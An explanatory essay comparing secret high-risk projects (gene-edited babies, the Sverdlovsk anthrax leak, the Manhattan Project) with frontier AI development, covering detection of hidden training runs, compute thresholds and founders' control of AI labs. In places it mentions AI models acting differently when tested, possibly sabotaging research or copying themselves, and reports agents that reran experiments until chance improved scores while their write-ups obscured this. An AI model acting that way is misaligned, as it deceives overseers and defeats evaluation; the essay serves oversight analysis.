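Many people outside He Jiankui's study knew of it or suspected it before it became public, though. *The Untold Story of the 'Circle of Trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reports that a public relations specialist hired by He listed five dozen of them. They included leading scientists in China and the United States, business executives, an IVF specialist and at least one Chinese politician, according to RNZ (2019).

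Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate, learned of the gene-edited pregnancy in April 2018 from an email titled "Success!" He objected that the experiment put the child's health at risk and wrote, "I'd rather not be kept in the loop on this" (Newser, *US Nobelist Knew About Gene-Edited Babies*). Choi and Marchione (2019) discovered from emails released under a public records request that Mello nevertheless remained an adviser to He Jiankui's biotech company (*American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*).

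Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, collected the reasons scientists later gave for not speaking up. Some weren't sure what He Jiankui intended, or thought somebody had talked him out of his plan. Others felt bound by confidentiality, and many pointed out that no international body existed to receive a report. Scientists who were unsure could have asked questions, and confidentiality is a weak excuse when a child's health is at stake. The lack of an international body was a real problem, but scientists could still have reported to China's health authorities or He's university.

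The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse suggests that a secret shared by sixty people ought to leak. If each of them independently had a 5% chance of stopping the project or making it public, the chance that nobody would do so is less than 5%. Each person's chance would have to be about 1% for silence from all sixty to be as likely as not. Some people on the list only suspected and some learned late, so the true figures are less striking. Still, the more likely explanation for the silence is that their choices weren't independent. They moved in the same circles, had the same idea of professional courtesy and were all unsure whom to tell. Each could also assume that somebody better placed would deal with it.

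Journalists exposed the experiment. *MIT Technology Review* published first, and the Associated Press, which had apparently held the story for some time, followed soon afterwards, according to Popular Science's *Scientists 'went rogue' and genetically engineered two human babies*. China's government ordered a halt within days, as AP's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment* (2018) notes, but the girls already carried the edited genes. A court later sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

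### The Soviet biological weapons programme and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing or stockpiling such weapons. It then secretly kept and expanded its programme for decades, as Infection Control Today's *TGen-NAU Study Generates Soviet Anthrax Pathogen Genome* recounts. The treaty had no inspectors. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

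An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The source was a military laboratory in the city, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military didn't tell even the local health authorities what had happened. Inhaled anthrax usually kills within days unless doctors give the right antibiotics promptly, so doctors might have saved more people if they had known the cause.

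News reached other countries that autumn, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of an accident at a weapons plant. Officials in Moscow kept to their story for ten years, according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and a leading expert on these weapons, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible. Even an expert who reasoned well could reach the wrong conclusion without access to patients, records or the site.

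Meselson got access in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. His team interviewed doctors and families and visited cemeteries to find out where the victims had been when they fell ill. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reports that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the military laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, animals had died along the same line. The strip matched the wind direction on a day shortly before the outbreak, a pattern that bad meat would be unlikely to produce.

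Local pathologists supplied a second kind of evidence. They had kept tissue and notes from the autopsies even though the KGB was confiscating records. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported that this material showed the victims had breathed in the spores.

Of the five cases, Sverdlovsk is the clearest example of secrecy itself probably causing deaths, because the military withheld information that doctors needed to treat patients. The Soviet authorities could also seize hospital files and keep foreign investigators out for thirteen years, which a company normally can't do without a government's help.

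### The Manhattan Project

The wartime project to build an atomic bomb was hidden more successfully from Congress than from the Soviet Union. The US Army ran it under General Leslie Groves, who answered to the secretary of war and the president, but most of Congress knew nothing about it. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who led an inquiry into military spending, asked about an unexplained plant in Washington state, and the secretary of war persuaded him to leave it alone. Truman got a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. Soviet spies worked inside the project, and a Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, had already guessed that it existed because American papers on the subject had stopped appearing.

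Scientists inside the project raised a safety question and took it seriously. Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic explosion might make nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to keep the reaction going until it had burned the whole atmosphere. He told colleagues, including Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion who led the theoretical division. Bethe estimated that the explosion wouldn't reach the temperature or pressure needed. But as Physics Today's *Manhattan Project astrophysics* explains, nobody had measured how readily the relevant reactions occur, so the scientists couldn't rule out ignition.

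A year after the first test, Teller and two co-authors, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out the argument in a classified report. They compared how fast burning air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose it as radiation. If the losses are always larger, the fire goes out. They found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature, though by a factor of only about 1.6 at the worst one, which was far hotter than the bombs of the time could make any large volume of air. They added that the argument was complicated, had little experimental support and deserved more work.

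This was serious checking, done in great secrecy. It worked because the question had a definite answer in physics, Teller could raise it without harming his career, and he took it to people who could prove him wrong. But they all belonged to the same small group, and the full written argument came after the test. In 1954, American weapon designers in the same secret system underestimated the yield of a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. The explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as predicted, and its fallout harmed Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. An outside reviewer might have made the same mistake, since the relevant measurements of lithium were scarce. Still, Castle Bravo is a reason not to treat the correct answer in 1945 as proof that the method was reliable.

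Scientists who disagreed with the project's purpose had a harder time than those who questioned its physics. In June 1945 a committee at its Chicago laboratory, whose members included James Franck, Leo Szilard and Glenn Seaborg, wrote *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). The report warned that dropping the bomb on Japan without notice would begin an arms race, and proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited place followed by international control. It also argued that the United States couldn't keep the science secret for long, and was proved right when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

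The committee did have a narrow way to reach the government. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a panel of senior project scientists linked scientists and policy makers. Arthur Compton, one of its members, wanted the Chicago scientists to take part in the decision. But the panel disagreed with them and advised immediate military use, and there is no good evidence that the secretary of war ever read the committee's report. The government had classified the report, so the committee couldn't take it to Congress or a newspaper. CERN Courier describes Compton and Robert Oppenheimer more favourably, as mediators between their colleagues and the government.

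A more open process might well have reached the same decision, given how many people wanted the war to end quickly. The scientists objected to who got to weigh their argument. They could settle doubts about a calculation among themselves, but whether to bomb a city was a political question, and the people who would normally debate it didn't know the question existed.

### Comparing the five

| Project | What those in charge hid | Who controlled it | Who else knew | Which check failed | How it came out |
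|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theranos | Which machines tested patients, and how often its own device failed | Holmes, through her votes | Laboratory staff; one director heard a warning | Board, investors, accuracy tests on the wrong machine | Staff, a newspaper and an inspection |
| OceanGate | Engineering evidence about the hull, but not the lack of classification | Rush | Staff, outside experts, a federal agency | Whistleblower process, rules for novel vessels | The implosion |
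| He Jiankui | The pregnancies, and the forged ethics review | He Jiankui | About sixty outsiders knew or suspected | Ethics approval, professional peers | Journalists |
| Soviet programme | The programme, and the cause of the outbreak | The Soviet state | Military staff; foreign governments suspected | A treaty without inspection | Leaks, then a field study 13 years later |
| Manhattan Project | Almost everything, including from most of Congress | Army officers and the president | Project scientists, a few officials, Soviet spies | Congress, and dissent that had to pass through the project's leaders | The government's own announcement |

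Lack of knowledge was rarely the only problem. In all five cases, someone outside the top leadership knew or suspected something important before the truth came out, but usually that person either couldn't act or wasn't convinced. George Shultz could have raised his grandson's warning with the rest of the board, and the workplace safety agency could have investigated Lochridge's complaint faster. More disclosure would have changed little in those two cases unless someone had also been willing to investigate the warnings independently.

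Theranos is the main exception, apparently because the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) had both a complaint and the legal right to inspect its laboratory. That right came from federal rules for laboratories that test people for medical purposes, so a company that only developed devices would not have faced the same inspection. AI rules that begin at release have a similar gap, because they don't cover development before it.

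### How much the cases can prove

These cases are a biased sample, because people write books about disasters but seldom about secret projects that went well. Suppose that 20% of secret projects end in disaster, and that the public remembers half of the disasters but only 5% of the successes. About 71% of the secret projects people remember would then be disasters. The same arithmetic applies to open projects, so we can't use a list of famous failures to determine which kind fails more often.

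Some secret projects have succeeded. Thousands of people broke German codes at Bletchley Park in Britain during the Second World War, and the public learned of it only in the 1970s. Openness also doesn't guarantee safety, because people can defer to those who want to go ahead even without secrecy or a controlling owner. NASA answered to Congress, and it launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on live television in 1986. Managers had overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could make the booster seals fail, and all seven crew members died.

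The record is also biased in the other direction, because secret projects that successfully hide their failures never get onto anyone's list. The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak was nearly one of these. People might still be arguing over whether tainted meat caused the outbreak if the Soviet Union had survived or the pathologists had handed over their samples. Nobody knows how many such cases are missing, so it isn't possible to correct for either bias with any confidence.

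Hindsight makes the warnings look more useful than they were. People in risky projects often object to something, and most of those objections are forgotten when nothing goes wrong. As a hypothetical example, say one project in ten is heading for disaster, and 80% of those projects produce an internal warning, but so do 40% of the projects that turn out fine. A warning then raises the probability of disaster from 10% to only about 18%, which is a good reason to inspect the project but a poor one to shut it down. Some adjustment of this kind also applies to Lochridge's and Cheung's warnings, even though they look right now.

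Secrecy is also hard to separate from the circumstances that came with it. Holmes hid her machines because they didn't work, so the secrecy was at least as much a result of the failure as a cause of it. He Jiankui presumably forged an approval because he expected an honest committee to refuse. Theranos had a launch date to meet, the Manhattan Project had a war to win, and the Soviet authorities could frighten witnesses. An honest and patient company that kept its work secret might do much better than any of them.

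So the five cases give almost no information about how often secrecy leads to disaster. They are better evidence about what happens between the two, because the records show who learned what and when. Inspectors found the missing Edison procedure after they gained access to the laboratory's records. Chinese officials stopped He Jiankui within days of the news, and Meselson changed his mind when he could study the victims. In each of these three cases, something changed soon after new information reached people who could use it, which is hard to explain by fraud or haste alone. But all three changes came after the harm, so they are stronger evidence that access corrects false beliefs than that it prevents disasters.

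### Where AI development is similar and where it isn't

AI companies share some of the conditions that mattered in these cases. Their staff see test results that outsiders don't, and a founder may have enough votes to ignore the board. Like Titan's hull, frontier models are new enough that examiners have no long record of similar products to compare them with. Rush used the hull's novelty as a reason to avoid outside review, but it is a better reason to seek review by people who can assess unfamiliar designs.

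The most important difference from Theranos is that a secretive AI developer might hide an ability its model has, whereas Holmes claimed an ability her device lacked. A fraud like hers gets harder to maintain as more customers use the product, and Walgreens had already noticed how many of its customers needed an ordinary blood draw. Customers won't discover a model's hidden ability if they never get the model, and the developer may benefit from that ability for as long as it stays hidden.

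Theranos's critics could also check its results against an independent standard by running the same blood on an established machine. Tests for dangerous AI abilities exist, but there is no comparable standard for checking whether a model would sabotage its developer's research. Unlike a hull or an anthrax spore, a model may also behave differently when it detects a test. An inspector who uses laboratory inspection methods could therefore collect accurate records and still miss the main problem.

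Other differences make AI projects easier to check than the older ones. A frontier developer needs large data centres and many skilled employees, and it usually wants to sell something. Several companies also publish material that Holmes would have hidden. Anthropic, for example, reported the concerning behaviour of Mythos in internal use. A company that publishes bad news about its models is probably far from the lone developer at the extreme end of the scale, although it still chooses which bad news to publish.

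The largest difference is the possible scale of harm. Titan killed five people, and the Sverdlovsk release was confined to a strip downwind of one laboratory. Theranos could void its faulty results and retest the patients it could reach. Nobody can recall stolen model weights, and a model that has copied itself to other computers might be just as hard to remove. In this respect, AI is closest to Teller's fear of a mistake that nobody could correct. Bethe could compare an explosion's expected temperature with the temperature needed for ignition. AI developers have no comparable calculation for whether a model is safe to use in developing its successor, so they have to rely on tests and on the judgement of the people who interpret them.

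## Whether a frontier AI project can stay secret

A new company would find it very hard to build a frontier model in secret, because the work takes so much money, hardware and electricity. Secrecy is much easier for an established company, since outsiders already know about its data centres and it only has to keep quiet about what it trains in them.

### What a leading training run takes

In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg puts the cost of the most expensive single run at hundreds of millions of dollars as of July 2026, about ten times the cost of training GPT-4 in 2023. Experiments cost far more than the run itself. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. Investors usually learn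 of sums that large. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published their spending when they listed on the stock exchange, which gave Denain and Wu figures for both. A billionaire or a government that pays for everything itself could avoid disclosing its spending in these ways.

The research institute Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest training run of known size, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Developers may well have exceeded that since. A run of that size would take roughly 186,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips three months at 35% of their top speed. Nvidia or a cloud company would know about a customer that large.

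Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* puts the largest training run at more than 100 megawatts, which is about as much as a small city draws. The electricity supplier and the officials who approve the building have to know about such a load in advance.

Developers rarely publish how many people work on a training run. In an older study of training costs, Epoch AI found that research staff accounted for 29–49% of the cost of developing a frontier model, so the teams were large or very well paid. These people have former colleagues, and rivals try to hire them.

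### Signs that outsiders can look for

A very large chip order suggests a large AI project but doesn't identify it. Five cloud and internet companies held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, and they buy chips for many customers and uses. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that frontier developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Some buyers also evade the official records. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At a guess of $30,000 each, that would be 100,000 chips.

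Cloud contracts are more informative because they connect a particular developer to particular hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. But the parties sometimes keep these deals secret. Google DeepMind belongs to a company with its own chips, so it doesn't need to rent from an outside provider. Ownership can also mislead observers about who is using the hardware. For example, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents some of its computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

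Data centre construction is hard to hide. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says the massive cooling equipment is visible from space. Analysts combine satellite images with building permits to estimate a site's power.

Epoch AI read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. Its analysts searched satellite images of the county, found a large patch of freshly cleared land, and recognised the buildings on it because they looked like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Images can also show whether a site is running. At the site Epoch AI calls *Meta Eagle Mountain*, the analysts saw cars parked at the entrances and signs that cooling fans were moving. The method works in China too, where Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page estimates the chips, power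 and cost of a data centre in Inner Mongolia.

Satellite searches can miss smaller sites. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that many data centres under 100 megawatts could add up to significant computing power. The Mississippi search also began with a tip about the county. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images as one check among several.

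Hiring is a less reliable sign of a secret project. Several senior researchers leaving for an unnamed start-up would attract attention, but a company that already employs hundreds of them can move people to a secret project without advertising a job. Staff and founders also disclose information, but oversight cannot rely on leaks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* describes a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, discussed the company's computing infrastructure in detail.

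### The papers that stopped appearing

Georgy Flyorov's discovery of the Manhattan Project is the classic example of learning from missing information. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart) describes how a group of physicists tried in spring 1939 to keep knowledge of nuclear chain reactions from spreading. They needed more than a year to get wide agreement. The main American journal, *Physical Review*, then held back sensitive papers, and published those on the discovery of plutonium only in April 1946 (APS News, 2024).

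In 1942 Flyorov, a Soviet expert on fission (the splitting of atomic nuclei), searched foreign journals for new work on the subject. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in Britain, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He concluded that both sides must be working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

His inference was strong because fission had been a busy subject and authors in several countries had stopped publishing on it at once. If a field normally produces twelve papers a year at random times, the chance of a year with none is about 1 in 160,000. If it normally produces one, the chance is 37%, so a year with none is very weak evidence of secrecy. Anyone could have read the same journals, but it took an expert to notice the missing papers.

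According to an archive note on a letter by Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the Soviet programme, Soviet scientists and spy reports together persuaded Stalin to start it on a small scale in late 1942 or early 1943. Flyorov's letter therefore didn't launch the programme by itself, though his inference about the Western work was a good reason to investigate. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* adds that the army recalled him from the front in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed that work.

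Flyorov also couldn't tell from the missing papers how far anyone had got. Germany had a uranium project, as he supposed, but it never came close to a bomb, while the United States tested one in 1945.

The same method would work less well on AI companies, which already keep many of their best techniques unpublished for commercial reasons, so an observer would be unlikely to notice a new silence. The observer would learn more if several researchers stopped publishing on one narrow topic but kept publishing on others.

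### Known data centres and unknown models

Outsiders can infer little about the models inside a data centre, even when the site is well documented. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page estimates that the Nebraska site has the computing power of 199,000 H100s, draws 237 megawatts and cost $9 billion. It lists Google DeepMind as the user but marks this as "speculative". Even if outsiders knew the user for certain, they couldn't tell a final training run from experiments, the production of training data or work on a model that the company never releases.

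If the size of a training run leaked, it would be only a rough guide to what the model can do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but didn't seem markedly better than smaller rivals, possibly because it lacked their improvements in method.

Anthropic's recent progress shows how much outsiders can miss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI), argues that someone who looked only at the company's public models could have seen a steady pace apart from one jump at Mythos. With the internal models included, the acceleration is hard to deny. Anthropic's existence and its training of models were public knowledge, so it was hiding only capability, which it could do by not publishing test scores.

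### What could make secret projects smaller

Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023. If that continues, a $500 million training run would cost about $100 million after four years, and better training methods would cut the cost further. But the computing power used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year, so a small project would reach a level the leaders had passed long before. That level could still be dangerous, but others would have had time to prepare for it.

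A quicker route is for a small group to take an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and train it further on a modest number of chips. This skips the most visible part of the work and is probably the easiest way to own a powerful model in secret. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight models six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability in October 2026. The group therefore wouldn't have a capability that nobody has seen before unless its own training added one.

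A developer can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. MiniMax used a higher share of its research computing on final runs than OpenAI did, as one would expect of a company that skips some experiments by copying what works. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to establish a pattern. Distillation is also risky for a secret project because the stronger model's owner can see the requests, as Anthropic did.

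### How much of the research still needs people

Automation could matter more than any of these, because it reduces the number of people who know the secret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that by November, OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, but failing 75% of complex coding tasks for running models.

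METR studied Anthropic for eleven weeks and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI assistance with 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it rests largely on tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

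AI does much worse when it has to come up with the idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training technique. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human technique that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, after Epoch AI adjusted for how much the model's method slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups obscured this. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still didn't fully match the human technique's gain.

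That was one technique, but *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) found much the same with two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

These findings fit together if AI currently multiplies the work of researchers without replacing their judgement. A secret project could then manage with fewer engineers, but it would still need people to choose directions and catch misleading results. To see how much that helps secrecy, suppose that each insider has an independent 1% chance of leaking in a year:

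| Insiders | Chance of at least one leak in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% |
| 500 | 99.3% |
| 50 | 39.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% |

Halving the staff makes almost no difference to the chance of disclosure, so doubling productivity wouldn't hide a project of this size, though cutting the staff twentyfold would. The real chances of disclosure are probably lower at every staff size, since the silence around He Jiankui suggests that insiders' decisions aren't independent, and an owner choosing ten people would choose loyal ones. With so few insiders, protecting each of them would matter more.

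Replacing staff with AI agents leaves fewer people who might talk, but it requires more chips. Udinmwen reports that some researchers' agents use up to $23,000 of computing a day. A new company would struggle to hide the extra hardware, while an established one would not.

### Computation thresholds and customer checks

A computation threshold lets regulators learn of a project before anyone knows what the model can do, because a developer can estimate the size of a training run in advance. The EU and California thresholds both depend on the developer to count its computation honestly.

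Outsiders would struggle to detect a training run that its developer didn't disclose. SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. On Denain and Wu's assumptions about chip speed and efficiency, it could reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in two to five days, too short a time for the run to stand out from the site's normal work. A developer could also spread the same run over nine months on 12,000 to 29,000 H100s. At the Omaha site's ratio of power to computing, those chips would draw 15 to 35 megawatts, well below the size at which satellite searches become reliable.

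Thresholds also count only the compute used to train a particular model, so they can miss a developer that uses a lot of compute on experiments or copies a stronger model with little compute. A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by early 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator could raise the threshold to keep the number manageable, but would then miss capable models trained with less compute.

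Cloud companies could independently report how much computing power a developer rents. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identities of their foreign customers and report those training large models that could be misused. A provider knows who pays, how many chips they rent and for how long, and it can report this without reading the customer's data. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost at least $120 million at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume, so a provider could hardly overlook it.

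A customer could still split the work among several providers, rent through front companies or go abroad. Regulators could detect split work by adding up each customer's use across providers. Customer checks don't cover developers that own their chips, so Google and SpaceX would need to report their own large runs. Even complete reports would show only that a project exists and roughly how big it is. To learn what the model can do, regulators would need a separate rule requiring developers to disclose internal use.

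## Judging who can overrule a lab's founder

Outsiders who know about a frontier project still need to find out whether anyone could make the person in charge stop. Much of the answer is in legal documents. A company's charter sets out the rights attached to each class of shares, and its bylaws cover meetings and disputes. An American company that wants to sell shares to the public must also file a prospectus, which summarises both documents and lists the largest shareholders. Private companies can keep most of this information confidential.

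### Six questions for the documents

1. Who elects the directors? The board has legal authority over the chief executive, so whoever fills most of its seats usually has the last word. It's worth counting seats as well as votes, because some classes of shares elect directors of their own.
2. Who can remove the chief executive? Normally the board can, but some charters reserve the decision for one class of shareholders.
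3. Are the directors independent? A director who does business with the founder, or whom the founder can dismiss at will, is a weak check.
4. Who can halt a release? The useful answer is a named person or committee with the power to refuse. A reader should also check whether that power covers internal deployment.
5. Who can amend these rules? If the founder can delete a safeguard alone, it is only a promise.
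6. Where would a dispute go? A public court can order disclosure and usually hears evidence in the open, while arbitration is usually private.

If the answer to each of the first five questions is the same person, that person already has the control a lone developer needs, and only the company's openness separates it from the lone-developer end of the scale.

### The arithmetic of ten-vote shares

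Dual-class shares let a founder control a company while owning a minority of it. In the usual version the founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one. If the founder owns a fraction e of the company, the founder has 10e votes for every 1 − e votes held by others, so the founder's share of the total is

10e / (10e + 1 − e) = 10e / (1 + 9e)

If a founder's shares each carry ten times the votes of other shares, the founder needs more than about 9.1% of the equity to hold a majority of the votes. A 5% stake gives 34% of the votes, a 15% stake gives 64%, and a 42% stake gives 88%.

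Elon Musk's stake in SpaceX, which owns xAI, doesn't fit the formula exactly. The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026) reported in April that he had about 42% of the equity and 79% of the votes. The formula would give him 88% of the votes, because it assumes that all the founder's shares carry ten votes and nobody else's do. At SpaceX, other insiders also hold ten-vote shares (Class B), and some of Musk's own shares carry one vote (Class A). If other people held about 6% of the company in Class B shares, that alone would lower his share of the votes from 88% to 79%.

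SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 3 June, has a later and better figure. It puts Musk's share of the votes after the share sale at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks handling the sale took up their option on extra shares. SpaceX (2026) later announced that they had taken it up in full, so 82.3% is the figure to use. The prospectus also gives 84.4%, which counts 350 million Class B shares that Musk could buy with stock options but didn't yet own.

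The share counts in the prospectus confirm this. Musk has about 5.22 billion Class B shares and 0.85 billion Class A shares, which give him 53.0 billion of the 64.4 billion votes. He holds about 46% of all shares, so the simple formula would give him 89.5% of the votes. Counting his Class A shares at one vote each lowers that to 88.2%, and also counting other people's 477 million Class B shares at ten votes each lowers it to 82.3%. His total includes 1.3 billion restricted shares that he will keep only if he meets performance and other conditions. He can already vote these shares, which carry about a fifth of all votes.

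The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of pension funds and other large investors, gives a higher figure of 88.4% in its letter to Musk, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026). This is probably a mistake, because according to the letter the sale would raise Musk's share of the votes from 85.1%, but selling new shares to other people lowers it. The table in the prospectus shows a fall from 85.1% to 84.4%.

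### Founders with most of the votes

RTÉ's *Musk and insiders to retain voting control of SpaceX after IPO* describes a nine-member board. SpaceX's Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five of the nine. Musk holds more than 90% of Class B, so he chooses those five alone, and his majority of all votes lets him choose the other four. He can dismiss any of the five by signing a written consent, without giving a reason or calling a meeting, so a director who opposed him could lose the seat the same day.

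Musk would keep this right even if he sold most of his shares. Class B shares generally become Class A shares when sold. He could sell more than nine-tenths of his stake, keep about 4% of the company in Class B shares and still choose five of the nine directors. A founder whose shares also carry a separate right to elect directors can therefore control the board with a stake below the 9.1% threshold.

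Only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. CalPERS, which runs pensions for California's public employees, and the controllers of New York City and New York State objected to this in a letter before the sale. Tully (2026) reports in *SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company* that they pointed out Musk can lose his job only if he votes against himself.

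Nasdaq doesn't require SpaceX to have a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for nominations and pay, because Elon Musk has most of the votes, which makes it a "controlled company." SpaceX intends to use these exemptions. One of its directors, Antonio Gracias, runs Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that leases computing equipment to xAI's subsidiaries under three agreements worth about $20 billion in total. A regulator shouldn't count Gracias as an outsider, though the leases don't prove that he would defer to Musk.

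So no director or ordinary shareholder could halt a model over Musk's objection. They couldn't change the rules either, because Class B shareholders must approve any change to the rights of their shares.

Tully describes SpaceX's rule on disputes as mandatory arbitration, which is nearly right. According to the prospectus, shareholders must first bring claims in the Texas Business Court, a state court for commercial cases. Claims go to arbitration in Houston only if another court makes a final ruling refusing to send them to the Business Court. Either way, shareholders give up jury trials, and they can't bring a class action unless the company agrees.

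Shareholders need 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the planned price of $135 each, to sue the directors on the company's behalf. Musk and Valor's funds each own enough, although Tully thought that only Musk was likely to. Smaller shareholders can combine their holdings, but few groups could reach the threshold without one of the largest investors. Those suing would then have to prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing breach of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. A claim that directors had merely been careless with a dangerous model would fail. Parties who challenge an arbitration award in court must also file their papers under seal as far as the law allows, so the public might learn very little even from a successful claim.

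Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta with a much smaller stake. He has more than half of the votes but less than 15% of the shares, according to *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026). He can elect and remove Meta's directors, and through them he can order or stop a release. But his power depends on how many votes he has, so he would lose it if he sold enough shares.

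Meta's small shareholders have also had an easier route to court. A group of them sued Zuckerberg and other directors in Delaware over the company's handling of users' data, and the defendants settled in July 2025, on the second day of the trial. A similar suit could bring out evidence about AI safety. Google DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, also has shares that carry ten votes each, and its two founders together hold about half the votes.

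### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Some AI companies have tried to give some control to people who won't profit from it. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Restructuring of AI Startups*, calls this "aligned structuring" and uses OpenAI's former cap on investors' profits and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as the two models.

The trust elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company designed the trust to insulate its five trustees from any financial interest in Anthropic. They also get advance notice of some important board decisions, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). None of the four current trustees is mainly an AI safety specialist. One runs a global health organisation, another heads a national security think tank, and the others are a former chairman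 of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist.

Anthropic filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, and the sale will add a second centre of power. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a single "Class F" share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost all shareholder decisions, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. Seven co-founders own it through a company. If most of them can't agree on how to use it, its votes follow the public shareholders' votes. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in that company for 90 days. Not everyone Anthropic calls a co-founder has a say in how the share is voted. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) found that Mann isn't in the group, though Anthropic still describes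 him as a co-founder.

Under these rules, no single founder controls Anthropic the way Musk and Zuckerberg control their companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would need at least three of the other six founders to agree with him. But as a group, the seven need almost no equity to keep control. Each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly 10% of the company. Lichtenberg notes that each could give away 98% of those shares and keep a say over the controlling vote. The seven would then own about 0.2% of Anthropic and still have just over half of the votes.

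On paper, the trust should win a disagreement with the founders, because the directors it elects are a majority of the board and a board can normally replace the chief executive. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees side with them. Outsiders can't easily check the terms because, as the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) points out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust agreement isn't public.

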